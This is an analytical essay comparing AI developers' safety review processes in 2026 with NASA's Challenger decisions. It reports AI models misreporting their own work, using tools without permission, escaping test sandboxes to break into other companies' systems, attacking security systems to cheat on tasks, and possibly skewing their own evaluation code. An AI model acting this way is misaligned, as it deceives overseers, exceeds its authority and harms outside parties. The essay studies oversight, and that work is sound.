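The automated research threshold has been the hardest to define. For it to be met, Anthropic must observe or expect a doubling in the rate of progress against two baselines. One is the pace it would expect without much help from AI, and the other is the fastest pace it sustained over at least three model generations before AI helped much. The trend must also look likely to speed up further. Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. If effective computing power, which combines more chips with better algorithms, normally grows ninefold in a year, it would then grow 9 × 9 = 81-fold, not 18-fold.

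### Who decides, and who can object

Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report every three to six months, and other employees criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who runs the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created to hold it to its public mission. The board and the Trust must approve the report only if the decision to go ahead rests largely on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the dangers other developers already create.

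Risk Reports cover models already in use, so they are not equivalent to NASA's flight readiness review, which took place before launch. Anthropic promises to publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model between reports. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves releases, but also interprets the policy, proposes changes to it with the chief executive, and receives reports of breaches. NASA's division chief at Johnson had a similar double role before the Columbia accident.

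Anthropic does not specify in the policy whom this officer or the internal reviewers report to, but they are all insiders in any case. For a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) asked its own Alignment Stress-Testing team for a review and published it. Outsiders could therefore read the team's views but not tell whether it could have delayed anything.

Several others can object, with different powers:

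- Employees can report a suspected breach anonymously, and can choose a recipient other than the Responsible Scaling Officer. At least 200 of them see the unredacted Risk Report.
- The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Trust, and receives quarterly updates on reported breaches.
- The Trust can demand an outside review and must approve the choice of reviewer.
- An outside reviewer reads a nearly complete report and publishes comments on it, but cannot stop a release. Anthropic has to commission a full review only if a model has crossed the automated research threshold and the public report leaves out important evidence.

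These powers are weaker in practice than on paper. The Trust had not asked for a review of the August 2026 Risk Report, as the commentator Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The founders and employees can also overrule the Trust if they act together, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz's reading of the company's stock-market prospectus.

### What changed between 2023 and 2026

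The first version dates from 19 September 2023. These are the most important later changes, with the reasons Anthropic gave.

| Date and version | Old rule | New rule | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024, 2.0 | Test every three months, with methods and safety margins fixed in advance | Test about every six months, and argue that the model is far enough from each threshold | Frequent tests crowded out better ones, and fixed methods went out of date |
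| 31 March 2025, 2.1 | Define the tests for the next safety level by the time a model reaches the current one | Reconsider all thresholds after each upgrade of the safeguards | Thresholds do not fall naturally into levels |
| 14 May 2025, 2.2 | ASL-3 security need not stop highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state | It need not stop any sophisticated insider, or any insider compromised by a state | Few employees could steal a model, and theft is not the likeliest route to harm |
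| 24 February 2026, 3.0 | Do not train or deploy a model capable of catastrophe without adequate safeguards | Follow the company's own plans and report on risk; the stricter safeguards become advice to the industry | A developer that pauses alone may leave less careful ones in front |
| 26 May 2026, 3.3 | A broader test of help with novel weapons | Count only models that can stand in for scarce experts | The new test matches the threat better |
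| 8 July 2026, 3.4 | Show unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance | Show them to at least 200 employees | Some details are too sensitive to share widely in a growing company |

Some revisions added to the rules rather than loosening them. Version 2.0 added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and version 2.1 added one for AI that helps state weapons programmes. Version 3.2, of 29 April 2026, gave the Trust its powers over outside review.

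The 2024 revision followed four lapses that Anthropic (2026) lists on its policy page. Staff finished one round of tests three days late. They replaced the autonomy tests that the policy specified, arguably without first changing the policy as required. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and tests in one field were not designed to establish the required safety margin. Anthropic judged the risk minimal in every case. It began tracking gaps in test technique, and it changed or clarified the rules behind the other three lapses. Changing a rule after a lapse resembles how NASA moved its limit for O-ring erosion to fit the erosion it found, although a three-day delay matters little and rushing tests makes them worse.

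Critics have paid more attention to a promise that Anthropic withdrew in March 2025, which was to define ASL-4, the next level, before it reached ASL-3. The essay *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation* accuses the company of failing to define ASL-4 in time. That is not quite right, because the promise no longer applied when Claude Opus 4 triggered ASL-3 protections in May 2025. But the timing hardly helps the company, which had withdrawn the promise less than two months earlier and narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in the same month that Opus 4 triggered it.

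### The commitment dropped in February 2026

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still included this promise and described the whole policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate protection.

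Version 3.0 ended that commitment. Anthropic now recommends stricter safeguards to the industry but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It cites a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops and the others carry on, the least careful set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen".

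Anthropic still makes some conditional promises to delay development. If it has a model past the automated research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until it matches their safety. It has not promised to delay when some competitors are close and careless, which is when people outside the company might most want somebody to stop.

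Whether the change was justified depends mainly on what a pause by one company would achieve. If rivals would soon release equally dangerous models anyway, stopping would prevent little harm and Anthropic would lose its influence. If rivals slow down when the leader does, or if Anthropic's own research drives much of the race, stopping could prevent a good deal of harm. Nobody has tested this, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in concluding that a pause would achieve little. Still, a promise a company does not intend to keep is worth little, and withdrawing it in public was more honest than breaking it later would have been.

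Mowshowitz doubted that the Risk Reports would be useful and now says he was wrong, because Anthropic has disclosed alarming facts that it could have kept to itself. But he no longer takes the thresholds literally. He expects that if a model crossed one in a way that seemed harmless, Anthropic would change the threshold or find a way round it. He thinks a company should honour such a rule even when it seems not to fit, because people rushing to release a model will always find reasons why it does not apply.

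The later changes to the automated research threshold show how hard that is to judge. On 2 April 2026, version 3.1 made clear that Anthropic meant a doubling in the pace of progress, not in researchers' productivity. Version 3.4 then excluded cases in which progress was much faster than it would have been without AI, but no faster than before. For example, progress might have slowed to half its old speed without AI tools but held steady with them. AI would then have doubled the pace, but the threshold would not be met. Anthropic says it wants to detect runaway acceleration, and a steady pace is not acceleration. Mowshowitz finds the new wording harder to follow but acceptable.

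### Learning or drift?

Barkett and colleagues suggest a way to tell whether a developer is learning or normalising deviance. If it is learning, they expect its revisions to follow new safety information and to qualify or strengthen the thresholds. If it is normalising deviance, they expect the revisions to follow competitive events, make the procedures more permissive over time and entrench provisions that adjust the rules to competitors.

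| Version | Safety information that may have prompted it | Competition, or a new model close by |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A year of testing, including the four lapses | Anthropic did not mention any |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No new finding cited | Claude Opus 4, in May |
| 2.2, May 2025 | A reassessment of who might steal a model | Claude Opus 4, in the same month |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Two years' experience, and growing trouble ruling out automated research | Competitors were the stated reason; Claude Opus 4.6 came out that month |
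| 3.1, April 2026 | Readers' comments on unclear wording | In March Anthropic had confirmed tests of a much stronger model |
| 3.2, April 2026 | No new finding cited | Anthropic did not mention any |
| 3.3, May 2026 | A reassessment of the threat from novel weapons | Anthropic did not mention any |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Internal discussion of the automated research threshold | An unreleased model stronger than Claude Mythos 5 existed by 15 July |

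Five of the eight revisions came alongside a new model or a mention of competitors, but this is weak evidence of drift because new models now appear so often. If a company launches one every two months, every date is within about a month of a launch.

The direction of the changes does not show whether they were drift or learning either. The conditional promises in version 3.0 adjust to competitors in the way Barkett and colleagues would expect from drift. They would count the qualified thresholds in versions 3.3 and 3.4 as learning, but a narrower threshold is also more permissive. And if Anthropic is right that pausing alone would make the world less safe, then news about competitors is itself safety information, so the test gives no clear answer for the revision that matters most.

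A stronger sign of learning would be a rule that Anthropic tightened after bad news, to its own disadvantage. It had bad news in the summer of 2026, including the break-ins it disclosed on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the 8 July version of the policy was still the latest in early November. That is weak evidence against learning, since a company can change its practices without rewriting its policy. Eight revisions by one company could not settle the question even if they all supported the same answer. Internal drafts and messages might, but investigators obtained the equivalent documents from NASA and Thiokol only after seven people had died.

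### The release of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in early February 2026, while version 2.2 of its release rules was still in force. That version set a threshold, AI R&D-4, for models that could fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to identify the main risks of the model pursuing its own aims and explain how it had dealt with them.

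Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted on 10 February that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". It had said the same in the system cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Test scores were no longer enough to decide the matter, so the decision depended on the opinion of its own employees.

Since 2024 the policy had required a positive argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. On a strict reading, if staff could not confidently rule out a threshold, they should have treated the model as if it had crossed that threshold. Anthropic did not declare the threshold crossed, but it wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, much like the one the threshold would have required. It gave the unredacted text to its Stress-Testing Team and technical staff, but published the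 report after the launch, so outsiders could not use it to question the release beforehand.

METR, an outside non-profit that tests AI models, later examined the February 2026 Risk Report's section on automated research, which covered Opus 4.6. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR therefore saw more of Anthropic's reasoning than the public did.

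Anthropic also disclosed in the system card that its staff, under time pressure, had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software for evaluating Opus 4.6. The Apollo essay quotes the company's warning that "a misaligned model could influence the very infrastructure designed to measure its capabilities". Evaluation software sets the model tasks, runs its answers and scores them. A model that repairs the scoring code could make a dangerous ability look weaker than it is, either deliberately or through an ordinary mistake, and the lower scores might look like good news.

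According to the essay, Anthropic followed no formal procedure and nobody independently checked the repaired software, but it gives no evidence for either claim. There is also no evidence that the repairs changed a result. The disclosure does show that a deadline affected how Anthropic tested the model, and that part of the evidence passed through the model itself. NASA's managers had a milder version of this problem when they relied on Thiokol's measurements of its own joint.

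### Whether the practices have changed

Judgement has become more important since February. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post by Mowshowitz about the company's second Risk Report, points out that the best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, meaning that models scored too well for the tests to tell them apart. Anthropic still had other measurements, including a test of how far a model could replace its researchers. Mowshowitz reports scores on that test of 54.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview, 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5 and 62.8 per cent for "Model 2", a stronger model that Anthropic kept for internal use. But somebody still has to decide what such a score implies about the speed of research.

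In the public version of the August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. It was less certain in the private version, writing that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (quoted in Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private report. In the ninefold example above, that would mean about 76-fold growth in a year instead of 81-fold, a difference that no current measurement could reliably detect. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the threshold.

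In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's whole research effort. Acting on a forecast is also sensible, since the research has already happened by the time a trend shows up in test results. But Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's website, and the company has not published enough of its forecasts for others to check them.

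The model's part in its own assessment has also grown, at least formally. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes Claude's review of the misalignment risk assessment. In it, Claude raised a concern, which Mowshowitz shares, that a developer who knows how it will measure a model may end up training the model to do well on that measure.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's rules does not prohibit using a model to build or repair its own tests. Anthropic recommends very high standards of evidence, including a careful check for manipulation by the models, once AI systems do much of the work behind a risk assessment. But this is part of its advice to the industry, which it has not promised to follow if other developers do not.

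### A rewritten rule and a waiver

In 1983 NASA waived its fail-safe requirement for the field joint but left the requirement in force for other parts. Few people outside the booster project understood what the waiver meant, and NASA's senior managers did not know about the launch constraint that Mulloy had waived six times. Anthropic, by contrast, changes the rule for all its models and publishes the new text beside a record of the old one. Anyone can read that record, and critics such as Mowshowitz have done so within weeks.

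A drawback of rewriting rules publicly instead of waiving them is that the original standard no longer applies. NASA waived its requirement for the joint but kept it in place, so the commission could show in 1986 that the joint fell short. Once Anthropic has replaced a rule, a model that would have broken the old one complies with the new one and isn't listed as an exception.

The closest Anthropic came to a quiet exception was an accident. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the filters meant to catch requests about biological weapons were off for 11 months of exchanges with contractors, 133 million in all. Nobody had approved a waiver, because the gap had gone unnoticed. Anthropic disclosed it in August and revised its February assessment of the biological weapons risk for the worse.

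By August, Anthropic had also raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". In its earlier report on Mythos Preview, it had called the overall risk very low but higher than for previous models. NASA's managers, by contrast, grew more accepting of O-ring erosion as the damage continued. The higher rating is probably the best evidence that Anthropic's reviewers have not drifted as NASA's did, although the same people word the ratings and decide what each one allows.

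The two versions of the August estimate are closer to what happened at NASA. In February 1985, the charts for NASA headquarters left out Thiokol's warning about cold. In August 2026, Anthropic's private report included the possibility that the company had already passed the factor of two, and the public version gave a firmer answer. At least 200 employees and METR could read the private wording, so the doubt reached further than Thiokol's warning had.

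Anthropic says it has now met the threshold with the most demanding recommendations. Under its May 2025 policy, anyone who thought its safeguards inadequate could have pointed to its promise not to train or deploy without adequate ones. Since February 2026, they have had to show either that Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors or that those competitors are all safer.

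## Release deadlines: shortened testing at OpenAI and Google, and a release that was stopped

OpenAI has twice had to answer reports that it shortened safety testing to meet a launch date. In September 2026 it dropped a model it had planned to release within weeks, because the model had done badly in safety tests. In each case OpenAI's leaders made the decision, largely on evidence from their own staff.

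### Who can approve or stop a release

OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company tracks three AI abilities that could lead to such harm: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research.

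Each ability has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold makes an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of danger, so OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development as well. The company must halt development until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough for a Critical model.

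Staff run automated tests on every model the framework covers and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own leaders. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or a test by outside experts. If the model has crossed one, staff write a second report, on the safeguards. The group then recommends releasing the model, testing it further or strengthening the safeguards.

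| Who | Role in a release | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation | The chief executive or a delegate, who can also decide without the group |
| Chief executive or delegate | Makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk | The board |
| Board, with its Safety and Security Committee | Can demand reports, reverse a decision or order a different course | Nobody named in the framework |

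The chief executive or the delegate also appoints the advisory group's chair, and its members for one-year terms. The reviewers therefore depend on the person they advise for their positions, much as NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for their budgets. OpenAI acknowledges that the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".

The board's committee is more independent. When OpenAI announced that the committee would oversee safety separately from management, its chair was Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and the other members were a technology executive, a retired general and a former general counsel of Sony. But the company's leaders brief the committee on safety tests before major releases. The committee could miss a problem if they left it out of the briefing, as NASA headquarters did when the people below it left out a problem.

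The review no longer depends only on OpenAI's promises. The company wrote a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the baseline requirements of California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. But OpenAI still sets its own thresholds and judges whether a model has reached them.

### The clause about rivals

OpenAI's April 2025 version of the framework allows it to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also judge that relaxing the safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge that it is relaxing them, and keep them stronger than the other developer's.

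Fortune (2025) reported that the new version divided safety experts, some of whom praised OpenAI for publishing it at all. The company had previously said it would not release anything it rated above "medium" risk.

How dangerous the clause is depends on how much of the harm attackers could do without OpenAI's model. Suppose a rival's unprotected model creates a 10 per cent chance of a disaster, and OpenAI's model adds an independent risk of 1 per cent with full safeguards or 5 per cent with weaker ones. Relaxing the safeguards then raises the total risk from 10.9 to 14.5 per cent, an increase of a third. But if the only attackers who get past the weaker safeguards are people who would have succeeded with the rival's model, the total hardly changes. OpenAI would make this estimate itself, while it was losing customers to the rival.

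The last condition keeps OpenAI from sinking to the level of the least careful developer, though it could end up only slightly above it. If every careful developer adopted the same clause, one careless company could lower standards across the industry. OpenAI must also admit an adjustment publicly, which protects against quiet exceptions like Mulloy's waivers of the launch constraint.

### A week for GPT-4o, and days in 2025

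The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risk in GPT-4o, released that May, into one week. Employees said that leaders had set the launch date and planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said that it had not cut corners, but that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the team responsible for the tests said that a week had been enough to finish them, but that testing so quickly was not the best way to do it.

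In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave testers from months to days. Testers had less than a week to check one forthcoming model, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025), a TechCrunch article that relayed the report. A person who had tested GPT-4, the flagship model of 2023, told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI said automated tests had made its work more efficient, and disputed that it was compromising on safety.

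Both accounts rely heavily on unnamed people, but OpenAI defended the GPT-4o tests by saying that one week had been enough, so it did not dispute how short they were. GPT-4o is therefore a fairly well-supported case of a launch date shortening a safety test, though not of a dangerous model being released. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI explained that its models' limitations had, until then, made it confident that they were safe to release in the areas it tracked. If so, a rushed test in 2024 could do little harm, just as the early shuttle flights could survive a little O-ring erosion. Rushing tests would be far more dangerous with the models of 2026.

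How much a short test misses can be estimated roughly. Suppose testers need *T* days on average to find a particular dangerous ability, and are equally likely to find it on any day they are still looking. The chance that they find it within *t* days is

1 − e^(−*t*/*T*)

If *T* is 60 days, a week of testing finds the ability 11 per cent of the time, four weeks 37 per cent and six months 95 per cent. With ten times as much testing per day, one week finds it 69 per cent of the time. The amount of testing matters more than the number of days, so OpenAI's reply about automation is coherent. But that reply holds only for dangers the automated tests cover, and a person exploring a model for two months may find something nobody had thought to test.

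### Old evaluations for a new Deep Think

A developer can also save time by relying on tests it has already done. In early 2026 Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini model spends longer reasoning about hard problems. Google cited the evaluations of the earlier model as evidence that the updated version was safe.

Google's reply is sensible if the update changed little. OpenAI's framework contains a similar allowance. If OpenAI has found a model to be below the High threshold, versions it fine-tunes or compresses from that model ordinarily need no further safety measures, unless there is reason to believe they are significantly more capable. But developers usually release an update because it is more capable, and old results can mislead once conditions have changed, as NASA's forecast of O-ring erosion did on mission 51-B. Google was in the best position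 to know how much Deep Think had changed, and outsiders could not judge its reply without new results to compare with the old ones.

### How long testing took in 2026

Dates that OpenAI published in 2026 give a rough idea of how long it tested one major model, GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August the company said it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber abilities in Astra and would expand its testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It released Astra on 3 September, first to a limited set of organisations, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

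The extra testing therefore took at most 27 days. Testing as a whole took longer, because before 7 August OpenAI had already run the evaluations that caused concern. But developers often keep training a model while testing it, so testers may have had less time with the finished version. Twenty-seven days is longer than the week of testing for GPT-4o and much shorter than the months that testers reportedly had for GPT-4.

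The public dates for OpenAI's other models that autumn show little more than the gaps between launches. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, described a "breakneck" pace, with GPT-6 Sol and Luna following Astra within about three weeks and GPT-6.1 Astra due in October. Short gaps leave little time to learn from one release before deciding on the next, but they do not prove that testing was short, since teams can test several models at once.

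OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes what the company did with the time. Astra scored 100 per cent on a public test of turning known software flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested it on a well-protected browser and operating system, and it broke into both. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold.

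The company also tested whether Astra would misbehave on its own. It gave the model very hard or impossible hacking tasks and left a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack them in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. This result is more reassuring the more tests the company ran. If Astra made no attempt in 50 tests, a true rate of almost 6 per cent would still be plausible, by the same calculation that put the shuttle's risk at up to 12 per cent after 24 safe flights.

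Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relied on other filters and monitoring to catch the rest. On 1 September OpenAI judged that the safeguards together "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The framework doesn't define that phrase numerically, so this was a judgement, like NASA's decision that O-ring erosion was acceptable. But OpenAI had much better evidence than NASA had, and had delayed parts of the release to gather more.

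### The training pauses

News reports in August said that OpenAI had also paused a large training run, and the company's own statements confirm this.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July | Began restricting its research after the Hugging Face incident, in which its models broke into another company's systems during a test; paused some training for two weeks |
| 7 August | Said Astra might be Critical, and paused internal work on it that did not meet stricter security rules |
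| 18 August | Said that its largest planned training run was on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Declared Astra Critical and its safeguards sufficient |
| 3 September | Released Astra |
| 25 September | Announced a second pause in training |
| 28 September | Confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra |

The two-week pause and the hold on the large run were separate. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the pause affected reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on models intended for release. The hold lasted longer and affected the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run. OpenAI continued smaller-scale training in the meantime, so it never stopped development altogether.

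It is hard to tell whether this satisfied OpenAI's own rule. Fortune (2026) read the framework as requiring the company to pause development once a model reached the Critical threshold. Until 1 September, four days after the large run resumed, OpenAI said only that Astra might have reached it. The company may have complied fully, because the duty to halt ends once it has specified good enough safeguards, and it had been strengthening its safeguards for weeks. But only OpenAI knows exactly when it decided which safeguards would be good enough. OpenAI also said in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model became Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was still in progress on 18 August, eleven days after the first warning about Astra.

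The pauses are nonetheless better evidence of learning than anything in Anthropic's revisions of its policy, because OpenAI tightened its practice after bad news and at its own expense. Before July, it mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest. Afterwards, it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its stronger models used tools. It estimated the computing power needed for this monitoring at about 20 per cent of that used by the work being monitored. It also said that the new security rules had brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

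One of the new rules also puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, which NASA's managers did not do before Challenger's launch. When monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

### Pressure from rivals and investors

NASA was trying to keep up with a flight rate it had promised to Congress and its customers. AI developers have made no such promise, but their rivals may release a better model next month and their investors expect growth. Both pressures were strong in the summer of 2026. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI announced its August pause days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. Both companies were preparing to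 go public, and a pause could put one behind the other.

Two weeks later Anthropic disclosed a pause of its own. It had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). If the pause began soon after the incidents came to light, Anthropic was probably already holding back some training when it said it did not need to slow down. A company's public statements about its pace may therefore be a poor guide to what it is doing.

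The two kinds of pressure also differ in who can relieve them. NASA's administrator could have cut the flight rate, and Congress could have accepted fewer flights, without soon losing the shuttle's work to a competitor. An AI developer that slows down alone may fall behind its rivals, as Anthropic argued when it dropped its promise to pause, so even a cautious company has a motive to wait for the others to slow down first.

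A joint slowdown would remove that motive. *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Anthropic's, Dario Amodei, joined other industry leaders in calling for a slower pace and stronger safety measures. But agreements between rivals to hold back their products are suspect under competition law, whatever the reasons for them. A company that pauses alone avoids that legal risk but bears a greater commercial cost.

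A government could set a common pace without that legal problem, but the American president, Donald Trump, did not want to. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quoted him as saying that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China. The White House favoured speed, as it had before Challenger, but this time the heads of two leading companies were publicly asking for a slower pace.

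The calls for a general slowdown may have been sincere, but they also suited the companies making them. A slowdown protects whoever is ahead, and a company that asks for one gives up nothing until others agree. OpenAI's delays that summer are stronger evidence of its intentions because it lost time and computing power by delaying.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026) first reported the decision in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, and called it a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety concerns. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help. OpenAI had planned to add it to ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October.

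Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two areas:

- Honesty about its own work. It did not always tell users truthfully what it had and had not done.
- Staying within its task, which OpenAI calls "scope authorization". It went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe.

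Both results concern alignment, or how well a model does what people want, rather than the dangerous abilities for which the 2025 framework sets thresholds. The framework mentions low levels of deception as one argument a developer can make for a capable model's safety, but it gives no pass mark. By September OpenAI had introduced alignment tests that could block the internal use of Astra and similar models. Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). That bar was therefore probably newer than anything in the framework.

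Researchers raised the concerns during internal testing. Under the framework, Altman or a delegate was then responsible for the decision, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group. It is unclear from Jain's explanation whether the group and the company's leaders agreed immediately or argued. If reviewers recommended against release and a reluctant chief executive accepted their advice, the episode would be strong evidence that the review can stop a release that leaders want. It would be weaker evidence if the leaders had already decided to drop the model, since the outcome would mostly reflect their own judgment.

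GPT-6.1 Astra's results also weaken Google's argument about Deep Think. OpenAI had called the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, its most aligned model up to then. Anyone relying on the predecessor's tests would have wrongly expected the update to behave about as well.

OpenAI said it would focus on making future, more capable models safer. A later model could get better results because of better training or easier tests. Outsiders could tell which only if OpenAI published results for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Astra and the later model on the same two tests, with the same pass marks.

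### What one stopped release can prove

The cancellation disproves the strongest version of the NASA comparison, in which insider reviewers under commercial pressure always give way. OpenAI's testers found a problem, the decision-makers heard about it, and the company cancelled a launch that was weeks away. Thiokol also recommended a delay, but reversed itself within hours when NASA, its customer, objected. OpenAI treated GPT-6.1 Astra's unreliability as reason enough to cancel, without requiring proof that the model would cause a disaster.

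One stopped release is very little evidence of how often OpenAI's reviewers catch unsafe models. Suppose GPT-6.1 Astra was the only model that year that OpenAI should have stopped. The reviewers then caught one out of one, but a review that catches only 5 per cent of unsafe models would have a 5 per cent chance of the same result. By the usual statistical standard, we can rule out only catch rates below 5 per cent. If other unsafe models got through unnoticed, the reviewers caught a smaller share.

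The decision was also easy in some respects. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than four weeks, so customers already had a strong model and OpenAI lost only an improvement, whereas grounding the boosters would have stopped all of NASA's shuttle flights. Three days earlier, OpenAI had announced its second training pause, after its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites, so another badly behaved agent would have been embarrassing. A model that misreports its work and uses tools without permission is also a poor product, so OpenAI had a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to stop the release.

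A harder test would be a model that customers love and that behaves well for nearly all of them, but that could help a few people make a biological weapon. The company would bear most of the cost of withholding it, while most of the risk of releasing it would fall on the public. The shuttle's O-ring problem was closer to this, because the flights looked successful until one failed.

Outsiders know the two areas in which GPT-6.1 Astra got worse. To judge the decision, they would also need to know its scores, the pass marks and when OpenAI set those marks. They would also need to know whether staff kept using the model internally, where an agent that exceeds its instructions can do damage without reaching a customer. Outside evaluators see some of this for some models, as the British government's testers did with GPT-6 Astra. The most useful evidence would be a list of releases that leaders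 approved over reviewers' opposition. The framework requires OpenAI to document the advisory group's decisions and reasoning, so the records for such a list should exist, but employees can ask only for a summary and the public has no right to see it.

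## The 2026 break-ins during testing: who found them and who investigated

OpenAI paused some of its training in July 2026 because its models had broken into another company's computers during a safety test. By the end of September, Anthropic, Meta and Google had confirmed similar break-ins by their own models.

All of the break-ins happened during cybersecurity evaluations, in which testers ask a model to attack a practice target to see how dangerous it could be. The testers usually turn off the filters that stop customers from using the model for attacks, because those filters would hide its full ability. The main protection for everyone else is then the isolation of the test environment, or sandbox.

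| Whose models | When they got in | Who noticed first | Time until the developer knew | When the public heard | Who gave the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, the victim | About nine days | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | Hugging Face, OpenAI and METR |
| Anthropic, three incidents | April onwards | Anthropic, in July | About three months for the earliest | 30 July | Anthropic, which later engaged METR |
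| Anthropic, a fourth | January | Anthropic, in August | About seven months | 9 September | Anthropic, which later engaged METR |
| Meta | By early August | Unclear | Unclear | 5 August | Meta, in a short statement |
| Google | May | Unclear | Unclear | September | Google confirmed it |

### OpenAI's models at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. On 16 July, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of the company's systems. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that Hugging Face had already contained the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) noted that the company did not know which model was responsible.

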